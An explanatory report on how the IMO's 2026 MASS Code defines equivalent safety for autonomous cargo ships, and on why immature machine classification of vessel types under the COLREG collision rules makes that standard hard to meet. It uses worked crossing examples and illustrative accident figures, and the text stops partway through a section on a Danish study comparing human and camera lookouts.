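# Equivalent safety for autonomous ships while object classification is immature

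## What autonomous ships are and who approves them

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship which, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that makes the rules for international shipping, and its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as the first worldwide safety code for such ships. The Code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not yet mandatory. Governments can test it first, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

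The definition of a MASS covers ships whose crew leave part of their work to software, ships with nobody on board that a person ashore steers over a communications link, and ships that choose their own course and speed. A conventional ship has a crew on board who run it under the existing rules, and more automation does not by itself turn it into a MASS. In a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the research institute SINTEF Ocean used "automation" for a control system's ability to do tasks that people commonly did, and "autonomy" for a ship's ability to operate to some degree independently of human operators. He argued that autonomy needs automation, but automation does not necessarily lead to autonomy. The IMO draws a similar line, treating a ship as a MASS when autonomous or remotely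 operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform.

Regulators expect a MASS to be at least as safe as a comparable conventional ship. Much of the difficulty is in keeping a lookout. The international collision rules assign duties partly by type of vessel, so a human or automated lookout has to recognise what each object is. Most people in the field think software is worse at this than at detecting objects.

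### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

In 2021 the IMO completed a review of its safety treaties to find out how they would apply to ships with varying amounts of automation. For that review it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists:

- Degree one: seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support, and some operations may at times run unsupervised.
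- Degree two: someone controls the ship from another location, while seafarers on board are available to take over.
- Degree three: someone controls the ship from another location, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The degrees are still common shorthand, but each one labels a whole ship, and a ship can move between degrees. Rødseth expected that a ship might run almost fully autonomously in deep water and calm weather, then need direct remote control in constricted waters with heavy traffic. Such a ship could go from degree four to degree three within a day. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2022) suggested re-evaluating the degrees with a focus on functions. It recommended separate requirements for each function in which an autonomous system replaces a human or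 a remote operator replaces a person on board.

Other bodies built their own scales. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) lists several: Lloyd's Register has levels AL0 to AL6, the Norwegian society DNV has modes that range from remote control to full autonomy, and the British defence regulator uses levels of control from 0 to 5. Calling a ship "level 4" therefore means little without naming the scale.

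The adopted Code uses modes of operation and contains no degrees of autonomy, although *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) reported that it defines four levels. For each mode, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a human or software performs them, who or what supervises them, and from where. The mode may change between phases of a voyage. Navigation has four sub-functions (voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution), and any of them can be autonomous or remotely operated. For instance, software could keep the lookout while an officer decides on every manoeuvre. A human master remains responsible in every mode. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if other people are.

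Knowing who or what keeps the lookout in each phase of the voyage, and who would notice a mistake, is a better guide to a particular ship's safety than its degree of autonomy.

### Who writes the rules and who certifies the ship

The IMO writes rules, but ships are approved by the Administration, which is the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. In the United Kingdom, the responsible body is the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Its autonomy team spent eight years in the working groups on the Code, according to the agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

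Under the Code, the Administration agrees the evaluation criteria with the applicant and assesses the design, the risk assessment and the tests. If the ship passes, it receives a MASS Safety Certificate. A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. A certificate becomes invalid when the ship changes flag, and the new Administration should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. Two governments could, in principle, reach different conclusions about the same ship.

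The Administration can also let a recognised organisation issue the certificate. In practice this is usually a classification society, a body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies them. The name has nothing to do with classifying objects at sea. The societies also contribute to the international rules. Their international association, IACS, proposed corrections to the draft Code jointly with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026).

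Three older treaties contain most of the rules, and the Code supplements them. The first is SOLAS, the 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea, which covers areas such as ship structure, stability, fire protection and equipment. Its drafters assumed a crew on board. The IMO's review found potential gaps wherever treaties rely on manual operations, bridge alarms, or people to fight fires and secure cargo. The Code applies where the Administration judges compliance with SOLAS or another instrument to be impracticable or insufficient.

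STCW, a 1978 convention, sets standards for seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. It fits a crew on board a MASS without much trouble, but fits people ashore less well. MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* reported an IMO working group's position that STCW does not apply to operators and masters in a remote operations centre, and that the Code would therefore have to cover their training. The IMO has since done this by making the STCW level the minimum qualification for remote operators.

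COLREG, the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea, contains the traffic rules for ships. Under the Code, a MASS should comply with COLREG and has no privilege over conventional ships. A yacht skipper who meets a cargo ship is entitled to expect the same behaviour from it whether or not anyone is on its bridge.

### From a sensor reading to a change of course

Suppose software is navigating a cargo ship north at 12 knots in open water. A small craft is 2 nautical miles ahead and 0.8 nautical miles to the left (port) of the ship's track. It is moving east at 5 knots, across the ship's bow.

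The ship may carry several kinds of sensor. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares what cameras, radar and AIS provide and what interferes with them. AIS, the automatic identification system, is a transponder that broadcasts a vessel's details by radio. Microphones are useful too, because vessels use sound signals, especially in fog.

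| Sensor | What it passes on | What interferes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Detailed colour images | Rain, snow, haze, low light, glare |
| Thermal infrared camera | Shapes of objects from the heat they emit, day or night | Warm backgrounds, heavy rain |
| Radar | Range and bearing of echoes, out to long range | Clutter from waves, rain, other radars |
| AIS receiver | Name, size, position, course and speed, as the other vessel broadcasts them | Transponders that are off, false signals, radio interference |
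| Microphones | Horns, whistles and bells, with a rough direction | Wind and the ship's own noise |

AIS gives the richest information for the least effort, but only about vessels that transmit, and many small craft do not. It also relies on senders being honest. The IMO has approved an alternative, the VHF data exchange system, which adds authentication to make false signals harder to send. The IMO expects the new rules to enter into force on 1 January 2028.

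*Object detection* uses the raw readings to determine that something is there, and where. In the example, that is an object about 2.2 nautical miles away, 22 degrees to port. Several sensors may pick up the same craft, so the software also has to match their readings. *NavEYE* (2026), a system for intelligent surface vehicles, first matches AIS data with radar data and then links the merged result to objects in the camera image. A bad match could make one vessel appear as two, or attach one vessel's name to another vessel's echo.

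*Object classification* labels the detected object, for example as a sailing vessel, buoy or vessel engaged in fishing, and usually adds a confidence score. It relies heavily on camera images because they contain the most detail.

Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next and passes on the object's course and speed. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be, compares this with the next measurement, and corrects its estimate according to how uncertain each of the two is. Prediction then extends the track forward. Let $r$ be the craft's position relative to the ship and $v$ its velocity relative to the ship. If neither vessel changes course or speed, they are closest after a time

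$$t = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}$$

at a distance of $|r + vt|$. Measured east and north, $r$ is (−0.8, 2) nautical miles and $v$ is (5, −12) knots. This gives a closest approach in about 10 minutes, at less than 60 metres. For a cargo ship, that is close enough to treat as a collision.

In the last step, the manoeuvre, the software works out which vessel has to keep clear, plans a path, and sends a course and speed to the steering and the engine.

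A chain like this can run from end to end without classification. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) describes a boat that used official charts to remove land from its radar picture, tracked moving vessels, predicted their motion with a Kalman filter that assumed constant velocity, and planned its path under COLREG. The boat covered 3.4 nautical miles on the Charles River in Boston and passed other moving vessels at close quarters. None of the steps in the paper's summary assigns a type to those vessels.

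When two vessels under engine meet on the open sea, what each should do depends almost entirely on their positions and motion. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which covers only this case, uses three kinds of encounter (head-on, crossing and overtaking) and two roles, giving way and standing on. Standing on means holding course and speed so that the other vessel can keep clear. An approach from within 10 degrees either side of the bow is head-on, and an approach from the right is a crossing in which one's own vessel gives way. A tracker supplies the position and motion needed to tell these encounters apart.

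### Detection is not classification

By now the ship's software has the range, bearing, course and speed of the craft on the port bow, and predicts a near-collision in 10 minutes. It has not determined whether the craft is under sail or under engine, and the radar is unlikely to settle this. Liu and colleagues put the angular resolution of X-band radar, the type better suited to small targets, at 0.5 to 1 degree, which at this range is a width of roughly 35 to 70 metres. A ten-metre yacht and a ten-metre motorboat are both much smaller than that, and either could be doing 5 knots, so a speed of 5 knots does not distinguish them either.

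If the craft is under engine, it must give way because the cargo ship is on its right, and the ship should stand on. If the craft is under sail, the ship must generally give way in open water. The duty changes even though every number in the calculation stays the same. A clear photograph does not always help, because a yacht with its sails up counts as a vessel under engine if its engine is driving it.

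Giving way to everything is probably the less dangerous default for the ship, but if the other craft is a motorboat whose skipper is already turning to keep clear, an unexpected turn by the ship can bring the two back towards each other. If the ship instead mistakes a sailing vessel for a motorboat, both vessels hold their course towards the same point.

An officer on a conventional ship would use binoculars to identify a detected object. How reliably and how early must a machine identify what it has detected for a ship that depends on it to be as safe as one with an officer?

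## What equivalent safety requires

How well a machine must identify other vessels depends on what "as safe as a conventional ship" means. The phrase is ambiguous, and a ship can meet it in one sense and fail it in another. Governments used the idea long before anyone planned crewless ships, to approve equipment that the safety treaties did not provide for.

### From equivalent equipment to an equivalent ship

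SOLAS is largely a list of what a ship must carry and how it must be built. In acts.co.za's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, regulation 5 of chapter I, on equivalents, lets the Administration allow a different fitting, material, appliance or apparatus, or "any other provision", in place of what the list requires. The Administration must first satisfy itself, "by trial thereof or otherwise", that the substitute is "at least as effective as that required by the present Regulations". The American rule in eCFR's *Conditions under which equivalents may be used* has the same "at least as effective" test but accepts only "suitable trials" as proof.

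This test works well for a new type of release hook, because someone can load the new hook and the standard hook until they break, but it works poorly for a lookout. The comparison is between one item and the item it replaces, so nothing in the regulation lets an Administration accept a weaker lookout in return for better fire protection. The standard is also what the rules require, regardless of what crews manage in practice.

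Regulation 5 covers only the requirements of SOLAS. The duty to keep a lookout comes from COLREG, a separate treaty with no equivalents clause for lookouts, so an Administration cannot accept a substitute for a proper lookout and would have to decide that what the software does is a proper lookout.

By 2013 Administrations were receiving enough unusual designs that the IMO wanted one procedure for reviewing and approving them consistently, so its Maritime Safety Committee approved the *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013, MSC.1/Circ.1455). The IMO reasoned that prescriptive rules can hold back innovation, and that designers will not invest in alternatives unless approval is predictable and makes full use of risk assessment. Risk assessment lets an applicant make a case for a design that has no standard counterpart to test it against.

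The IMO first applied the principle to autonomous ships in its 2019 interim guidelines for MASS trials, MSC.1/Circ.1604. Under these guidelines, a trial should be at least as safe as the existing treaties would make it. They do not cover commercial service. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records a later proposal to review the guidelines once the Code existed, which an IMO working group decided was outside its remit.

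### The standard in the MASS Code

The Code applies the principle to the whole ship. The IMO put the standard in the preamble, the objectives, the evaluation criteria for approval, and the chapter on risk assessment. The wording varies slightly, but each time the aim is a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The preamble and the evaluation criteria add security and environmental protection. The Code does not quantify this level or define a conventional ship.

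"Expected" is an odd word for a technical standard because it could refer to the safety conventional ships achieve, which is a matter of statistics, or to the safety people are entitled to demand of them, which is closer to what the rules say. The wording is more exact elsewhere. Security on a MASS should be "not less than that of a conventional ship", and remote operators need qualifications "not less than" those in STCW. The safety clauses lack this wording. The omission probably matters little in practice, since ensuring a level of safety means reaching or exceeding it, but the required level still depends mostly on how "expected" is read.

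Besides this comparison, the Code sets an absolute limit, which it calls intolerable risk. Neither a manoeuvre to avoid a collision nor a fallback state should create an intolerable risk to the MASS, other ships or the marine environment. A designer could not defend such a risk on the grounds that conventional ships run it too. But the Code defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the Administration has to decide where the limit lies.

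A MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, so a designer cannot assume in the safety case that other vessels will stay out of its way. A ship that is safe only when yachts carry transponders the law does not require is less safe than a conventional ship in those waters.

Under the Code, crew on board and remote operators should always be "able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, whatever the ship's accident rate. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) argued in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that required human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She also doubted whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Under the adopted definition, a process is autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified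 conditions", so a function can qualify while a person stands by. Her point still matters for equivalence because an owner who proved that an unsupervised ship had fewer accidents than a crewed one would not have met the Code.

### What binds an owner today

The Code is only guidance for now, and nearly all its provisions use "should". It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and the IMO invited governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, or government ships in non-commercial service.

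The mandatory version is to come with a new chapter of SOLAS, after a phase of collecting experience from ships in service. According to the IMO, several delegations thought entry into force in 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it as the target, recognising that it might have to revisit the date. The road map includes a step to check whether the mandatory Code is mature enough and, if necessary, change the date.

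Until then, the Code is not binding, and ships must still comply with SOLAS. An Administration that follows the Code should record any resulting exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificate. An owner applying now may therefore have to argue both that each substitute is at least as effective as the item it replaces and that the whole ship is as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be.

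### Three readings, tested on one ship

Suppose the cargo ship from the earlier example works a coastal route among merchant ships, fishing vessels and, in summer, many yachts. Software keeps the lookout and decides on manoeuvres, and a master ashore can intervene. The software tracks radar targets better than an officer would and does not get tired, but it more often mistakes small sailing boats for motorboats. Is this ship as safe as a conventional one?

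**Matching the officer function by function.** The assessor lists what the officer of the watch does (seeing, hearing, identifying, judging the risk, deciding, manoeuvring, talking on the radio) and checks that something on the MASS does each of these at least as well. This is close to the SOLAS test for equipment. It also suits the Code, which addresses matters "at the functional level" and splits navigation into sub-functions. While object classification is immature, the ship fails this test at identification, however well it performs the other functions.

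The main advantage of this reading is that an assessor can test functions before the ship enters service, without waiting for accidents. The tests also show the designer what to fix. The objection is that this reading ties the machine to the human way of doing the job. An officer who cannot identify a craft may slow down, call it on the radio or go round it, so a weakness in one function need not lead to a collision. A machine could also compensate, perhaps in ways no officer would use.

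Conversely, lookout software and avoidance software might each match the officer in separate tests but fail when used together, for instance if the avoidance software treats every label as certain, even one given only 60% confidence by the lookout software. The Code covers this in principle by stating that whoever assesses the risk of one function should consider the consequences for the others.

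**Matching accident outcomes.** Here only results count, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Other vessel | Collisions per 1,000 ship-years, conventional ship | Collisions per 1,000 ship-years, MASS | Deaths per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ship | 6 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Fishing vessel | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Small sailing boat | 1 | 3 | 1 |
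| Total collisions | 10 | 8 | |

The MASS has 20% fewer collisions than the conventional ship but hits three times as many sailing boats. Multiplying each row by its deaths per collision gives 2.8 deaths per 1,000 ship-years for the conventional ship and 4.15 for the MASS, an increase of almost half. The MASS therefore passes if the assessor counts collisions but fails if the assessor counts deaths. Even a ship that passed on both measures could put yacht crews at greater risk.

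It is hard to justify using safety gains for merchant ships to offset losses for yachts. One of the Code's objectives is for all ships to "safely coexist without impeding or negatively impacting each other", which reads more naturally as a protection for each kind of vessel than as a target for overall safety. The people on the yachts also get nothing in return for the extra risk.

Equivalent safety can also be read as compliance with the rules, meaning that an autonomous ship must do what the treaties require of any ship. A ship that sometimes mistakes a sailing boat for a motorboat fails this test, because it may hold its course when it should give way. Doing so breaches COLREG even if the sailing boat gets clear.

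If the owner reprogrammed the ship to give way to every small craft, collisions with sailing boats might fall below the conventional ship's rate, and the ship could then meet a standard based on outcomes. It would still break COLREG whenever it had a duty to stand on, unless it turned before any risk of collision existed. It would also still fail at identification.

A ship can label everything correctly and follow each steering rule to the letter, but always wait until the last lawful moment to act, when an experienced officer would often have acted sooner. COLREG leaves a lot to judgement, with terms such as "safe speed" and "good seamanship", so two ships that both appear to comply can have quite different accident rates.

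The Code has elements of all three readings. A MASS must comply with COLREG even if its accident record is good. The criteria for evaluating its level of safety combine the Code's own requirements with a risk assessment, which concerns outcomes. Matching functions is then mainly evidence about outcomes, and it may be most of the evidence available for a ship with no service record. The most defensible standard is therefore that a MASS should comply with the rules and be no more dangerous than a conventional ship to any of the main groups it meets. The ship in the table does not meet either requirement.

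### Which conventional ship

A conventional ship that is merely legal could be one that follows the rules as written, with an officer who keeps a proper lookout throughout the watch, or one that has valid certificates but a tired officer catching up on paperwork. A mediocre software lookout might do better than the tired officer but much worse than the attentive one. The ship that follows the rules as written seems to be the right comparison under the SOLAS test, which is based on what the regulations require.

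A MASS that is as safe as the average ship could still be more dangerous than most ships, because accidents are probably spread unevenly. Suppose 90 ships out of 100 have an accident rate of 1 and the other ten have a rate of 11. The average is (90 × 1 + 10 × 11) / 100 = 2, so a MASS that matched it would have twice the accident rate of nine out of ten ships. It would be a large improvement if it replaced one of the ten high-rate ships, but nobody can assume that it would.

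The other extreme is to compare the MASS with the best conventional ship, a new one with a well-rested crew and the same cameras and radar. There is a good argument for requiring the same sensors. If a MASS with thermal cameras has fewer collisions at night than an older ship without them, the cameras may be the reason, and the owner could have fitted them and kept the officer. But few ships have the best crew, so requiring a MASS to match the best ship would set a higher standard than equivalence.

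A competently run ship of similar size and age, with comparable equipment, seems the fairest comparison. It fits the word "expected" better than the average ship or the best ship, and it is roughly what the owner would otherwise have bought.

The MASS should also be compared with a conventional ship on the same route in the same conditions. The Code lets a MASS operate within limits on conditions such as visibility, sea state and traffic, and gives the example of a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A MASS that sails only by day in light traffic would probably have a lower collision rate than the world fleet even if its lookout were poor. The unit also affects the comparison. A slow ship spends more hours at sea per mile, so it can have a lower collision rate per hour than a faster ship but a higher rate per mile. Collisions per encounter would be the most informative measure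 of a lookout, but using it requires counting the encounters that end without a collision.

Equivalent safety also depends on which harms are counted. The Code's main clause on risk assessment lists persons on board, the environment and the safety of the MASS, but not people on other vessels. Friedman similarly criticised the draft for generally dealing with risks to the ship's systems and neglecting the risks those systems could cause. Other clauses of the adopted Code partly fill the gap. Under them, systems should minimise the threat to human life and other ships, and a fallback response should avoid harm to both.

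The omission matters most when a ship has no crew. Fires, falls and enclosed spaces kill seafarers on conventional ships, and having nobody on board prevents these deaths. But if an assessor adds up all deaths, a MASS could kill more people on yachts in collisions than a conventional ship does and still appear equally safe. Counting deaths on board separately from deaths on other vessels avoids this.

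Accident statistics are less help than one might hope, because serious accidents are rare. In the early 2020s the world lost a few dozen ships of 100 gross tonnage or more each year, out of a fleet of roughly 100,000, and only a small share of these losses came from collisions. Taking 30 losses a year as a round number gives one loss per 3,300 ship-years. If accidents happen independently at a rate $\lambda$ per ship-year, the chance of having none in $n$ ship-years is

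$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

which falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that MASS are no more likely to be lost than other ships, their owners would need about 3 × 3,300, or roughly 10,000, ship-years without a single loss. A fleet of a hundred MASS would take a century.

Less severe accidents are more common, so their rates can be checked sooner. At the invented rate of 10 collisions per 1,000 ship-years, 300 ship-years without a collision would be enough. For collisions with small sailing boats, at 1 per 1,000 ship-years, it would take 3,000 ship-years. So the accidents that poor classification is most likely to cause could be among the last to show up in the statistics, and an Administration approving one of the first ships has to rely mostly on tests and analysis.

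### Is "as safe as" the right bar?

Some people would say that matching a conventional ship's safety is not enough for a new technology. They worry about mistakes that no one has foreseen and about software errors that repeat across ships. If one officer misjudges a yacht under sail, the officer on the next ship will probably get it right, but a thousand ships running the same software may all make the same mistake in the same light. Two fleets with the same average accident rate could therefore have very different risks of a bad year. Part of the extra risk would fall on people who never agreed to it.

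A reasonable reply is that uncertainty justifies stronger evidence that a ship meets the target, rather than a stricter target. Requiring strong evidence already builds in a margin. In the test above, MASS must complete $3/\lambda$ ship-years without an accident. If they were exactly as safe as conventional ships, they would pass only 5% of the time. With half the accident rate they would pass about 22% of the time, and with a tenth of the rate about 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore has to build something much safer than the baseline, although the target is only equality.

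This deals fairly well with the unforeseen mistakes but less well with the repeated ones, because the calculation treats accidents as independent, and accidents caused by a shared software fault are not. The Code calls for the risk assessment to consider random, systematic and systemic hazards, but only ship by ship, so no applicant has to account for the same fault on a thousand other ships. An Administration could address this directly, for instance by limiting how many ships receive a new software version at once. That seems better targeted than a general requirement to be, say, twice as safe.

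The argument against a higher bar is that it can keep out a safer ship. Suppose a MASS has 8 collisions per 1,000 ship-years, conventional ships have 10, and this time no group is worse off. If regulators require 5, owners will keep running conventional ships. Over five years, a fleet of 1,000 conventional ships would have 10 more collisions than the same number of MASS. Those extra collisions are easy to overlook because nobody would attribute them to the regulator. The IMO had a similar concern, and one of the Code's objectives is to avoid unintended regulatory barriers to new technology.

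The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the regulator knowing that the figure is 8. Before the ship has much of a record, the true figure might be 4 or 16, so waiting has some value because it narrows the range. The argument also leaves out the option of improving a conventional ship. If most of the gain comes from better sensors and alarms, an owner can fit them on a crewed ship now and get much of the benefit while the officer continues to identify the yachts.

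Neither argument is a strong reason to set a target other than equivalence. They do suggest being strict about the evidence and starting with routes and conditions where misidentifying a vessel is unlikely to lead to a death.

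## What a ship's lookout must recognise, and how well people do it

To test how well a MASS identifies other vessels, an assessor needs a list of what the ship must identify. COLREG does not contain one, but the assessor can compile one by noting each place where a ship's duty depends on what its lookout has recognised. Likumi.lv's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972) has the full text with amendments up to 2001. The lookout rule has the same wording in the IMO's current edition, *COLREG* (2026).

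Under that rule, Rule 5, every vessel must always keep a proper lookout. The lookout has to use sight, hearing and any other suitable means the vessel has, and must be good enough to show what is happening around the vessel and whether a collision is possible. A ship without microphones therefore has a gap in its lookout, however good its cameras are. *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, by Margat and Stadermann for the German Aerospace Center, reviews the legal question of whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing. Most of the writers it cites think sensors can count, but they disagree about whether the IMO has to amend Rule 5 first.

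Under COLREG, an officer who is unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume that there is. The same applies to doubt about whether the ship is overtaking another vessel or meeting one head-on. COLREG has no default for doubt about the other vessel's type. The officer can slow down to gain time, as Rule 8 requires when necessary, but the designer of an automated lookout has to decide what the ship should assume in the meantime.

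### Types of vessel

Rule 18 contains most of the duties that depend on type. A ship under engine must keep out of the way of four types of vessel:

- a vessel not under command, which cannot manoeuvre because of some exceptional circumstance, such as a failed rudder
- a vessel restricted in its ability to manoeuvre by its work, such as a dredger or cable layer
- a vessel engaged in fishing
- a sailing vessel.

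The table lists these and a few other distinctions that matter to a cargo ship, with the signals that reveal them.

| What the lookout must recognise | Signal by day | Signal at night | Likely result if the ship takes it for an ordinary vessel under engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing vessel | Sails, without a cone pointing down | Sidelights but no white masthead light | The ship holds its course when it should give way |
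| Vessel engaged in fishing | Two cones, point to point | Green over white if trawling, otherwise red over white | The same, and the ship may run over the gear |
| Vessel not under command | Two balls | Two red lights | The ship waits for a vessel that cannot move clear |
| Vessel restricted in its ability to manoeuvre | Ball, diamond, ball | Red, white, red | The same, with possible danger to cables or equipment |
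| Vessel with a long tow | Diamond | Three white masthead lights | The ship steers between the tug and its tow |
| Vessel at anchor | One ball | White lights, no sidelights | The ship waits for a vessel that is not going anywhere |
| Vessel constrained by its draught | Cylinder | Three red lights | The ship gets in the way of a vessel that has little room to turn |

COLREG defines most of these types by what the vessel is doing, so a vessel's outline is not enough to identify its type. A trawler heading home with its nets aboard is an ordinary power-driven vessel. So is a motorboat trolling lines, because the lines do not restrict its movements. A yacht using its engine with its sails up should hoist a cone, point down, and a lookout that misses the cone will treat the yacht as a sailing vessel.

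Some classification mistakes matter much more than others. If a cargo ship mistakes a sailing vessel for a trawler, it still has to keep clear, but it may misjudge how much room to leave, because fishing gear can extend more than 150 metres from the boat. If it mistakes either of them for a motorboat, it may hold its course when it should give way. Overall accuracy gives these errors equal weight, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right 90% of the time.

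The type of vessel does not always determine what each ship must do. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the vessel it is overtaking, whatever its type. In a narrow channel, sailing vessels and vessels under 20 metres long must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only within the channel, so the lookout also needs to judge length.

### Lights, shapes and sounds

A lookout has to tell the signals in the table apart at a distance, which is harder than on paper. A ball must be at least 0.6 metres across, though vessels under 20 metres long may carry smaller shapes. At one nautical mile, a 0.6-metre ball is barely larger than the smallest detail a good eye can make out, but binoculars with sevenfold magnification make its shape fairly clear. A camera with 2,560 pixels across a 55-degree view, like those in a Danish trial described below, covers about 0.7 metres per pixel at that distance,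 so the ball is less than one pixel wide. A ship with such cameras also needs one that can zoom in, just as an officer needs binoculars.

COLREG sets minimum distances at which lights must be visible at night, from 6 nautical miles for the masthead light of a vessel of 50 metres or more to 1 nautical mile for the sidelights of a vessel under 12 metres. A ten-metre motorboat must show a white light visible at 2 nautical miles, but the lights of a ten-metre yacht under sail may not be visible to a ship ahead until the two vessels are 1 nautical mile apart. Sailing boats under 7 metres may have only a torch, which someone on board must show in time to prevent a collision. A lookout must also follow lights over time. Margat and Stadermann give the example of a buoy that flashes twice and then once more. Software that treats each flash as a separate object will not recognise the buoy, and the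 ship's rolling makes this mistake more likely.

The duties change in fog because Rule 18 and the duty to stand on apply only to vessels in sight of one another. Under Rule 19, a ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether they are getting too close and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. Both vessels have this duty, whatever their type, so classification matters less and neither ship can wait for the other to act. Hearing matters more, because a ship that hears a fog signal from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision.

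One long blast means a vessel under engine that is moving through the water. One long and two short blasts could mean a sailing vessel, a fishing vessel, a tug or several other types, so a lookout who heard the signal perfectly still could not tell which it was. A whistle on a vessel under 20 metres long typically carries only half a nautical mile.

An automated lookout also has to determine whether the rules for fog apply. Vessels are in sight of one another only when one can be "observed visually" from the other, and COLREG does not address whether a thermal image counts as visual observation. If the software counts one, the ship might stand on when it meets a yacht whose skipper cannot see it and expects both vessels to follow the rules for fog.

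Distress signals include red flares, orange smoke, flames on the vessel, a fog signal that sounds continuously, and a person slowly raising and lowering outstretched arms. In 2007 the IMO rewrote the annex that lists them, according to Sailtrain, but these signals are still on the list. The lookout has to distinguish the arm signal from a friendly wave, and the continuous fog signal from the intermittent one that a vessel normally sounds in fog. A ship that misses a distress signal may sail past people who then drown, and the failure would not appear in collision statistics. Under chapter 21 of the MASS Code, the master should comply with the duty to help people in distress, but the chapter does not specify which signals the ship should be able to detect.

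### The crossing example, worked through

In the earlier example, the cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots, and a small craft on its port bow is heading east at 5 knots. They will nearly collide in 10 minutes.

If the craft is under engine, the ship must keep its course and speed under Rules 15 and 17. If the craft is under sail, the ship must take "early and substantial action" under Rules 16 and 18. A natural choice is to turn left and pass behind it. The table shows how close the two vessels come if they act at once, ignoring the time they take to turn.

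| Ship's action | Craft holds its course | Craft turns right and heads south |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its course | Under 60 metres | 0.8 nautical miles |
| Turns 30 degrees left | 0.9 nautical miles | Under 40 metres |
| Turns 30 degrees right | 1.0 nautical mile | 1.5 nautical miles |

Suppose the ship mistakes a motorboat for a yacht and turns left. The motorboat's skipper, who has to give way, turns right to pass behind the ship. Either turn alone would have been enough to avoid a collision, but together they lead to another near-collision in less than 8 minutes. Under Rule 17, even when a stand-on ship is entitled to act, it should if possible avoid turning left for a vessel under engine on its port side. Software that misidentifies the motorboat as a yacht will not apply this restriction.

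If the ship mistakes a yacht for a motorboat, both vessels hold their course. The ship can still avoid a collision, because Rule 17 allows it to act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not keeping clear, but it loses time. Each minute of delay before a 30-degree left turn reduces the closest distance between them by about 160 metres, so a turn with 3 minutes left gives a distance of only about 540 metres. At night, with the yacht's sidelight visible at only 1 nautical mile, the ship would have less than 5 minutes from first seeing the light.

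Turning right gives a good distance in every case, so a designer might have the ship turn right for every unidentified craft. Like giving way to every small craft, this could breach the duty to stand on unless the ship acted early enough. On a busy coast, it might also take the ship into the path of other traffic.

### The costs of different errors

Missing an object altogether is usually the worst error. The software has no track of the object, so nothing triggers a call to a person or a second check. The risk is greatest for objects that radar and AIS may also miss, such as kayaks, boats without a radar reflector, and containers lost overboard. If the software only mislabels an object, it still has the track and can measure the closing distance.

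False alarms can be dangerous, even though turning to avoid a cloud uses little fuel or time. An unexpected turn can create a new risk of collision with a real vessel, and an operator who has dismissed ten false alarms in one watch may dismiss the eleventh alarm without checking. Designers also have to balance false alarms against missed objects, because software set to report fainter objects will usually report more things that are not there.

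The same applies to labels. Let $p$ be the probability that a craft is under sail, $S$ the expected cost of standing on for a yacht, and $G$ the expected cost of giving way to a motorboat that should have kept clear. Giving way has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{G}{G + S}$$

If $S$ is nine times $G$, the threshold is 10%. The ship should then give way even when the software assigns an 85% probability to the craft being a motorboat, so it should not simply act on the most likely label. The drawback is that, near the threshold, nine out of ten craft the ship gives way to are motorboats. The calculation also relies on the probabilities being accurate, so that one in ten craft given a 10% probability of being a yacht is a yacht.

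### How well people keep a lookout

The Technical University of Denmark and the company FORCE Technology compared human and electronic lookouts for the Danish Maritime Authority, which wanted to know whether a ship's bridge could be left unattended for short periods. In the summer of 2018, navigators on three Danish ferries wore glasses that recorded where they were looking, and cameras on the ferries filmed the same waters (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, *Electronic Outlook*, 2019). The researchers later ran the camera footage through a neural network and compared when it first classified each object with when the navigator's eyes first rested on that object for at least a tenth of a second.

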